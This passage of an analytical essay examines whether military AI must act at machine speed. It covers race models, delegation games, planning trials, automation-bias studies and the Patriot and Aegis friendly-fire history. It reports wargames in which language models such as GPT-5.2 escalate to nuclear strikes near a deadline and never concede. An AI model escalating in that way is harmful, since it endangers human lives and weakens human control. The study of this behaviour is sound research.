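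In their model, Ahern and colleagues gave Blue's hierarchy and Red's random network 2,100 fighters each and equally lethal weapons. Red won over a wider range of strategies, which they attributed to its denser connections. However, Red's natural speed was also slightly higher. A simplified version of the model that ignores the connections inside each side gives a similar pattern of wins, so the difference in natural speed may explain much of Red's advantage.

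The outcome also depended on how losses affected the will to compete. When losses weakened a side's focus on its enemy, Blue could lead for most of a battle and still lose. When losses made a side try harder to get ahead, many battles ended in stalemate. In another run under the same rule, Red tried so hard to get ahead of Blue that it fell out of step internally. Its effectiveness plunged and did not rebound as it had before, and its numbers then fell steadily.

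Ahern and colleagues call the networks caricatures, chosen for illustration. Related papers add strategic choice on both sides. *Adversarial Decisions on Complex Dynamical Systems using Game Theory* (Cullen, Alpcan and Kalloniatis, 2022) applies computational game theory to the combined model. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Decision Making* (2023) uses "a single stylised use-case" to examine how the two sides should divide their resources. These models show that cohesion can matter as much as pace, but they don't measure how much either matters in a real war.

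### The choice to delegate

Even if delegation helps in a fight, a state still has to decide whether to delegate when its rival faces the same choice. A small illustrative game, again with invented numbers, separates two questions that the tempo argument tends to merge. Both sides start from restraint, where each has a payoff of 0. Delegating lowers a side's payoff by c, which represents accidents and the risk of escalation. A side that delegates alone gains G and ends with G − c, while its rival loses L. If both delegate, the advantages cancel and each ends with −c.

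Matching a rival who has already delegated pays when L is greater than c. Going first pays when G is greater than c. With c = 3, one's own result is:

| Gain and loss | Delegate alone | Match a rival who delegates | Hold back when the rival delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 5, L = 5 | +2 | −3 | −5 |
| G = 2, L = 5 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| G = 2, L = 1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

With G = 5 and L = 5, delegating is better whatever the rival does. Both sides therefore delegate and end at −3, although both would be better off at 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is usually what people have in mind when they call automation inevitable.

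With G = 2 and L = 5, a side does best to delegate if its rival does and hold back if its rival holds back. This is an assurance game, in which restraint is stable as long as each side trusts the other. If q is the probability that the rival will delegate, delegating is the better bet once q exceeds (c − G)/(L − G), which is one in three here, so a side may delegate even though it thinks its rival will probably hold back. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly suggests that in cyber operations, fear of what an adversary may delegate could speed up delegation more than real advances in capability do.

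With G = 2 and L = 1, restraint is best even if the rival delegates, because the rival's automation does less harm than one's own would. A fourth combination, such as G = 5 and L = 1, produces a game of chicken, in which each side wants to delegate only if the other doesn't.

Kendall's statement that a side with a human in the loop will lose is a claim about L, and Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment compares L with c. We can't tell from either whether G is greater than c, which determines whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Even if a side must match a rival who delegates, it may be wrong to delegate first. A side that can switch to automatic operation quickly, as an Aegis crew can, also loses less by waiting to see what the rival does. But if an unanswered first strike would be decisive, a side may be unable to wait.

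Many writers begin with the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests AI models on such games. In one, a defence minister chooses between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. The scenario says that accelerating alone brings "a decisive edge in the air", which sets G above c before the minister has any evidence. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit.

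*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges such payoffs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It grants that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that the upside may be smaller than advocates think, and that racing adds to the risks and makes opponents more likely to race. In the delegation game, these arguments would mean that G is too high, c is too low, and q depends on one's own choice.

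Suppose a disaster that would cause each side a loss of D becomes possible as soon as either delegates. If the rival has already delegated, the disaster is possible whatever one does, so D doesn't affect the decision to match. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this logic to model a race to AGI in which players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". But D does matter to a side that would be going first, since nobody faces the disaster until someone delegates. It also matters if a second automated force makes the disaster more likely, as it might if the two systems react to each other. The paper's result fits best when each side is sure that the other is about to delegate.

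### The safety race

The strongest version of the tempo argument concerns states and companies that adopt AI before it is ready. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

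Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose n teams all choose the safety level s, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when skill counts for less.

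Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The table bears on the tempo argument in two ways. First, the danger depends heavily on how much a team gains by skimping on safety, which is a property of the technology. If μ is 4, dropping every precaution makes up for only a quarter of the range of skill, so teams have much less reason to do it. Second, knowing about capabilities increases the danger. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front, while a team without that knowledge has less reason to.

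The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that everyone chooses once, without seeing the rivals' choices. The trade-off between safety and speed is less sharp if testing also makes a system work better, as Work hoped the Pentagon's tests would. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, developers who skip safety procedures move faster but may suffer a setback during the race and lose what they have gained. That risk gives a developer a self-interested reason to be careful even when it doesn't trust anyone else.

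The race changes again when rivals can watch and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the size of the gap.

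The shared danger does not cancel out here. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium found among strategies that depend on the current state of the race. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which firms level with each other keep to the threshold. In between, both are possible, much as in the assurance game. Starting from the threshold, pacing together beats racing together when the effective risk of disaster is at least (1 − g)·(α − β), where α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability and β is how fast it shrinks with its rival's. If α − β is 4% a year and the threshold moves at half of racing speed (g = 0.5), pacing is better once the risk reaches 2% a year. Even when the risk is above that level, two firms can still end up racing, since each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

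Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and when firms are more patient. Fudenberg and Koh assume the firms count only their own lost profits, and note that firms that cared about wider harm would pace more readily. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though a government has aims besides profit. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), economists already understand well how competition leads to too little safety, and the paper's contribution is to separate the causes and estimate their size.

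Two models seem to disagree about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities makes a race safer, while Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy it. The results probably differ because rivals can react to each other only in the second model. In the first, teams choose once, so they can use information only to judge how much risk to run. In the second, firms choose continually, so they can use it to notice when a rival speeds up and respond before its lead grows. Most military rivals can react in this way during peacetime, but a government can see a new missile on a launcher more easily than a change in the software that controls when it fires.

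## Wargames and experiments on decision speed

In the race formula from the previous section, speed helps a side only when its actions succeed more often than they backfire, but the numbers in the examples are invented. Researchers have measured some of the real values by timing officers and software on the same planning problems, running language models against each other, and giving people a few seconds to identify an aircraft.

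### Drafting attack plans

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, staff and software had to plan strikes on assigned targets using only the aircraft and weapons allotted to them. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, 2025). The AI tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan. Claude added that some of the AI-generated plans would not have worked.

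The U.S. Air Force's own account was more positive. According to *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and were about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force thought a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted that the press release was enthusiastic while the general's tone was measured.

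Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. A planner who spent only 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours per problem, so checking the plans would take far longer than drafting them. Software can rank the plans and show a commander the top three, but the commander then depends on how well the software ranks them as well as on its speed.

The third trial took place in Las Vegas, with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated fight. Six companies and an Air Force unit supplied the tools. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account by Henley, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team responsible. He said the tools produced plans in under a minute that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes, and that 97% of the plans from the best tools were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19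 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard. His team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Breaking Defense contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

These numbers probably overstate the machines' advantage. They compare the best tools (97%) with people in general (48%), when a fair comparison would set best against best or average against average. Henley does not give the number of plans or explain who judged them. The speed figures are also inconsistent, since Ohlund said the tools were up to 90% faster, but going from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95%. Weather entered the simulation only when organisers announced it by hand, for example by closing an airfield. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

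Even so, the gap in drafting time is too large to be an accident of the test, though it supports a narrower conclusion than that of the tempo argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a commander takes five minutes to check a plan. The whole process then takes 24 minutes when people draft the plan and six when software does. Removing the check as well would cut it to one minute, so software drafting alone provides 18 of the 23 minutes that full automation would save. If the decision window is ten minutes, the force gets its answer in time with the commander still in the loop. The check would make the answer late only if the window were shorter than six minutes. Ohlund presented the tools as a way to go faster while people make the final decisions.

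### How much accuracy speed is worth

A language model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) usually gives better answers but takes longer to produce them. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off using models from one family, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. They also compressed the models by storing the parameters less precisely. Compression makes a model faster, but too much of it ruins the answers.

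In one test the models traded on a simulated exchange that replayed the prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024. Whenever an opportunity appeared, the models raced to respond, and a quicker answer got a better price. The results for the day included these:

| Model | Response time | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, uncompressed | 1.30 seconds | +17.2% |
| 14 billion, partly compressed | 0.71 seconds | +26.5% |
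| 14 billion, compressed further | 0.62 seconds | +12.9% |
| 14 billion, compressed further still | 0.56 seconds | 0% |
| 7 billion, uncompressed | 0.62 seconds | −3.3% |
| 7 billion, compressed | 0.39 seconds | −12.9% |

The slowest model made money, while models that answered two or three times as fast lost money. When the larger and smaller models both took 0.62 seconds to respond, the larger one gained and the smaller one lost. Speeding up the smaller model increased its losses, as the race formula predicts for a side whose actions backfire more often than they succeed. But speed helped the larger model until compression damaged its answers.

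Kang and colleagues tested only two stocks on one day, so the exact figures mean little. A gain of 26% in a day also suggests that profits were far easier to make on the simulated exchange than on a real one.

Their other test was the fighting game *Street Fighter*. A model with 3 billion parameters that answered in about 0.2 seconds did best, beating both larger, slower models and a model with 1.5 billion parameters that answered in 0.14 seconds. Answering faster than about 0.2 seconds did not help because each move in the game takes that long to perform. Weapons have similar limits, since a launcher that needs several seconds between shots gains little from making each decision a tenth of a second faster.

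Compressing the 3-billion-parameter model until it answered in 0.18 seconds cut its win rate against the uncompressed version from 80% to 12.5%. Smaller differences may be luck. For example, the win rates at two milder levels of compression, 80% and 72.5%, differ by only three matches out of 40.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, found a case in which a better but slower model scored lower than a faster one. Their tests have no opponent, but the situation keeps changing, and a program applies the model's last answer until a new one arrives. In one scenario, the program must pause a call recorder while a customer reads out card details. Lin and Wang measured the share of time that the applied decision was correct, with updates arriving at intervals from half a second to eight seconds.

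OpenAI's Astra, set to a low level of reasoning, was right 99.9% of the time when delay was ignored but only 49.5% of the time when it was counted, mostly because its answers were out of date when they arrived. Jev, a commercial model that answers in 0.23 seconds, scored 62.4% without delay and 58.5% with it. With delay counted, Jev did better overall, but Astra was ahead in a family of scenarios about debugging software.

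Lin and Wang's formulas show when this happens. If a model is right with probability U, takes L seconds to answer, and the right answer changes every D seconds on average, the share of time with a correct decision is roughly

U × (1 − L/D)

as long as L is shorter than the time between any two changes. Take a slow model that is right 99% of the time and needs three seconds, and a fast one that is right 70% of the time and needs a quarter of a second (invented figures again). If the right answer changes every five seconds, the slow model's decision is correct 40% of the time and the fast one's 67%. If it changes once a minute, the slow model wins by 94% to 70%. The two are level when the right answer changes about every ten seconds.

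Whether speed matters more than accuracy depends on how fast the right decision changes, which depends on the fight rather than on the rival's machines. In a missile raid, the right decision may change every few seconds. In a campaign, a decision about which bridge to destroy may stay right for days, in which case an hour's delay would do little harm.

The best system in the study paired a fast model, which answered first, with Astra, which then corrected it. The pair kept a correct decision in force 69.5% of the time, more than any single model. Such pairs worked best when the fast model was already fairly good. The arrangement resembles a person on the loop, but it depends on being able to undo mistakes, as when a program restarts a recorder it wrongly paused, and most missiles can't be recalled after launch.

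### People with seconds to decide

Supervision also depends on how people treat a machine's advice when time is short. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as wing and tail shape. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

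In most rounds, the participants then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and made right or wrong at random. They could keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds where they had the choice. People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see a familiar pattern in which beginners are overconfident and experts are more careful. A human analyst described as thoroughly tested swayed people more than an AI described the same way, but when both were described as still in training, the AI swayed them more.

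The experiment is less informative about time pressure. People changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds always came last, and they seem to have combined a shorter time limit with a more heavily obscured picture, so the results don't show the effect of having three seconds less.

A bigger problem is that the task was hard even without a clock. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, or 53%, when guessing would have got 50%. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice, so many of the changed answers may have been sensible. They are also poor safeguards, because if they overrule a machine that is usually right, their review adds errors as well as delay.

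Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were under 26 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds, against 23% for the others. (On another measure, the figures are 6.5% and 11.6%.) The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training, but testing made almost no difference to the comparison group.

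Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may explain the gap, but admit that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets had less need of help, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the comparison group. In the original study, too, people who did well in practice were less likely to change their answers. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

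Still, the cadets' results are encouraging for keeping people in the loop, because they suggest that an army can choose, and perhaps train, reviewers who neither accept all of a machine's recommendations nor ignore them. Such reviewers matter because automation bias can turn approval into a formality, as it seems to have done with some Patriot crews in 2003.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports, which Hill and Gerras relied on, that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target the Lavender system proposed. Citing later reporting, they write that the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the important decision was the commanders' earlier choice of that level.

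### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

The studies so far score single decisions, but escalation builds up over many decisions by two sides, and researchers usually study it with wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study of how autonomous forces might affect deterrence, recommended that analysts examine whether new systems and new ways of using them could escalate a conflict. It also called for more wargames with other scenarios. This is sensible because a single game can show that a path to war exists but gives little evidence of how often real governments would take it.

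Language models make it easier to play many more games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Stronger models have since come out. On each turn, each side predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

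Some games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. Others had a deadline, a stated turn on which the crisis would end. Leaving out the games in which a model played a copy of itself, the results were:

| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Payne rated actions on a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median highest level per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game it showed restraint for most of 18 turns and then, close to the deadline, launched a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted from the earlier restraint that GPT-5.2 would hold back again.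 Payne says GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war and reached it twice by accident, though some of his footnotes describe the same moves as choices.

This is weaker evidence than it appears that time pressure makes AI dangerous, for two reasons. First, Payne did not play the same scenarios with and without a deadline. The games with deadlines included one about the survival of a regime and one about fear of a first strike, which would push many players towards extreme measures even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges the problem but believes that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios for the deadline to be the main cause. Playing each scenario both ways would settle the question.

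Second, the deadline limited the number of turns, not the time to think. On every turn the models wrote out an assessment, a forecast and a decision before acting. The games therefore test what a player does when it expects to lose unless it acts by a certain moment. They do not test machine speed, but they bear on the tempo argument because a government that believes a slower side is certain to lose may feel it is in the same position. If Payne's reading is right, that belief could itself cause escalation, whether or not it is true.

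The models rarely backed down, whatever the pace. None chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time. But the rules did not force escalation. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one of them was slowly losing territory.

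These results describe language models, and people may behave differently. Payne cites earlier work in which language models were markedly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the models' choices changed easily with the wording of the scenario. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also set AI players against each other, in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. They conclude that the source of escalation is unknown and should be studied. For now, it is hard to say whether a model escalates because of the crisis, its training or the wording of its instructions.

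### Applying the results to war

Laboratory experiments can measure how long a task takes, how often people and machines get it wrong, and how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in speed. Advocates of speed usually leave these measurements out. In experiments on both trading and *Street Fighter*, slower players won, which rules out the simplest version of the advocates' claim, that the faster side always wins.

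But the designers of an experiment decide how heavily to penalize delay. Kang and colleagues made the price get steadily worse as a model took longer, and Lin and Wang chose how often the situation changed. Their findings show the effects of a given pace, but only records of real engagements can establish the actual pace of a battle.

Participants in these studies also had little at stake. The cadets received a small bonus on their course mark for completing the survey and faced no penalty for misidentifying an aircraft. Real crews might perform worse than the participants because of fear and exhaustion, or better because of years of practice. Real enemies also adapt, but the prices in the trading test came from a recording, so no opponent could mislead a hasty model with the kind of false signals that White warns about.

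Most importantly, none of these studies had a force that needed human approval fight one that did not, which is the comparison the tempo argument is about. A direct test would have the same force fight the same opponent with and without the approval requirement, vary the length of the decision window, and count false engagements as well as victories. The DASH trials could supply part of the answer with fairly little extra work. Henley reports how long officers took to draft a plan, but not how long they took to check a machine-drafted one.

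## Air and missile defences that fire under human supervision

For about 40 years, crews of the US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis and Phalanx have been able to switch the human approval step on and off. This is the nearest real equivalent to a trial of the same weapon with and without human approval. In that time, the crews have shot down both incoming missiles and friendly aircraft.

### How little time there is

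A missile that flies a few metres above the sea stays behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can first see a missile at a height of five metres from about 28 kilometres away. Suppose the ship's interceptor flies a kilometre a second and must meet the attacker at least two kilometres out. The time between first sight and the last useful launch then depends on the attacker's speed:

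| Attacker | Speed | Time to decide and launch |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drone | 50 metres a second | 8 minutes 38 seconds |
| Subsonic missile | 300 metres a second | 85 seconds |
| Supersonic missile | 900 metres a second | 27 seconds |

The radar needs part of that time to form a steady track, and allowing for a second shot in case the first misses leaves even less. If tracking takes ten seconds, the crew has 17 seconds to deal with the supersonic missile but more than eight minutes for the drone. The same ship can therefore keep a person in the loop against the drone but not against the missile.

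A ballistic missile comes down from above, so the horizon matters less, but it falls much faster. At 1.5 kilometres a second it covers the last 30 kilometres in 20 seconds. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks a person cannot take a direct part in such an engagement because it has too many steps and too little time. In one Patriot engagement in 2003, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

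Earlier warning helps with some of this. A radar plane can see beyond a ship's horizon, and satellites can detect a ballistic missile's launch minutes before the missile lands. Commanders can use those minutes to alert a battery and decide in advance how to treat the raid, but not to examine each track that appears on the battery's own radar in the last half-minute.

### Semi-automatic and automatic

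The operator is in the loop in Patriot's semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

Once the crew sets Phalanx to automatic, the gun searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, and the crew's role is to stop it firing if something looks wrong. Aegis gives the crew finer control. Before a fight, they can write rules for which kinds of radar tracks the system may engage by itself, for instance by speed, height and direction, and require their approval for everything else.

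Patriot's automatic mode gives its crew much less to adjust. In his later account, *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which operators can influence an engagement once it has begun. An engineer at the main contractor told him the company had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, the first American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

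Safeguard was built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where no airliners or friendly fighters fly, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft of every kind. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that its automatic mode could not handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably enough for use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

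### From the Gulf War to 2003

The Army changed its mind during the Gulf War of 1991. Semi-automatic mode was too slow for Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, so crews switched to automatic. In this case, human approval was the slow step, as the machine-speed argument assumes. How many Scuds Patriot stopped remains in dispute, and Hawley takes no position. But the Army believed it had a great success, and that belief matters for the later accidents. Hawley had also heard stories of near misses, in which the automatic mode came close to attacking friendly aircraft.

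Hawley argued in 1992 that the Army would run into trouble if it kept relying on automatic mode. He wrote a paper summarising research on people and automation and applying it to air defence, but it had no effect. The Army went on to use less experienced crews and train them less. Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information did not reach operator training or battle procedures. Hawley described the units' culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

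During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units made 11 engagements. Nine hit ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly fire, destroying a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killing three aircrew.

Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was coming for them. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had less than ten seconds to do so. That deadline existed only because the system had misidentified a friendly aircraft. This is a weak point in the tempo argument as it applies to supervision, because the time available to decide depends on what the target is, which is what the person is supposed to check.

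After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not shoot. This improvised way of putting a person back in the loop failed.

Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated the batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so any launcher made ready would fire, and the first one available did. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

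There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. As it neared the predicted point, it switched on its seeker, which found the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort after the launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

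Commanders had restricted the automatic mode to ballistic missiles, but this did not protect the F/A-18. Such a restriction works only if the machine can tell missiles from other objects. Commanders had also attached approval to a command that also meant "get ready". A separate command that meant only approval would have been safer.

A classifier can be very accurate and still produce errors on this scale, because friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. If a system mislabels one friendly track in 10,000, and sees 20,000 friendly tracks and ten real missiles, it will report about 12 missiles, about two of them friendly aircraft. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same logic could suit Safeguard, which would have seen almost no friendly tracks, and be dangerous in Patriot.

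### The vigilance problem

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The accidents did not surprise Hawley, who led the laboratory's study of their causes.

Supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one, and people do it badly. The laboratory did not find that the operators were lazy. A supervisor has little to do from moment to moment but many indicators to watch, and it is hard to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens. A supervisor who rarely handles an engagement also gets out of practice, so he notices trouble later and needs longer to work out what is going on. As a result, approval is slowest in engagements with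 the shortest decision windows.

Experience can make this worse. If a display is right 999 times in 1,000, a soldier who always agrees with it is right just as often, so he doesn't learn from routine work that agreeing with it is different from checking it. The laboratory's staff concluded that Patriot crews had shown automation bias, which researchers have also produced in aircraft-recognition experiments.

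The Army's own board criticised the "rote drills" that had prepared crews for routines, and judged Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little preparation. Hawley's team blamed the soldiers less than the decisions designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing what those tasks were or whether a person could do them.

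American law and policy require human control over such weapons. Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the requirement, and that developers and users claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode. On this view, whether a human is "on the loop" depends on the crew as much as the machine.

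### When people were slow or wrong

The Navy's experience in the Persian Gulf complicates the conclusion from 2003 that people should simply take back control. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had been tracking the aircraft and had radioed it, but Iraq was not then an enemy and the ship did not fire. Its Phalanx was on standby. A lookout saw the missiles only seconds before they struck.

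Stark is the clearest case of a ship being hit because its crew had not let its defences fire automatically, but it is less clear that switching Phalanx to automatic would have saved the ship. The gun was at the stern, and the captain would probably have had to turn the ship to give it a clear view forward. The officers also had minutes, not seconds, to recognise the jet as a threat and prepare, and they used that time badly. The main failure was in judging what the aircraft might do, and firing faster would not have corrected that.

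On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but sailors in the combat information centre reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigation found that the captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part.

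A person approved the Vincennes attack, and the Aegis system's data were more accurate than the crew's reports of them. An advocate of automation can fairly cite the case against the assumption that human approval is a safeguard. But it does not show that an automatic Aegis would have held fire. The crew would have written its rules beforehand, and under a rule such as "engage an unidentified aircraft that comes this close and does not answer", the system would have killed the same passengers. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat, so the time available did not make the mistake unavoidable.

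The 1988 Vincennes disaster became a standard case in the study of how people work with machines. Hawley's team reviewed some 20 years of human-performance documents on Patriot and found no mention of it, although Patriot had much in common with the ship's Aegis system. The Army might have learned from the Vincennes some of what it later learned from Patriot's own failures in 2003.

The Navy made a similar error in December 2024, during operations against the Houthis in Yemen, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F that was about to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Both aviators survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* attributes the mistake to the cruiser's crew, who misidentified the jet as a threat.

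The Navy's investigation found that the captain had lost awareness of the situation and that his team did not help him regain it. It also found that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the carrier's group, and that people on board did not challenge the decision forcefully enough. The crew, not software, chose the target. They were expecting missiles and mistook a friendly aircraft for one, as Patriot's software had done with the Tornado. The Navy needed much the same remedy as in the Patriot case, which was a better shared picture of where its own aircraft were and practice in doubting the first report.

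### Phalanx and the Red Sea

Phalanx has hit the wrong target both when people were supervising its automatic mode and when an officer ordered it to fire. In February 1991, as an Iraqi missile approached a group of ships, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, which was in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and hit Missouri with several rounds. In June 1996 the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing the target in an exercise. An officer had given the order to fire before the plane was out of the way. Both crew members ejected.

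Phalanx's short range limits the damage from such errors, but it also leaves time for only one attempt to stop a missile. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers that distance in a little over five seconds. Nobody could have asked for permission in that time, so the tempo argument is right for this last layer of defence.

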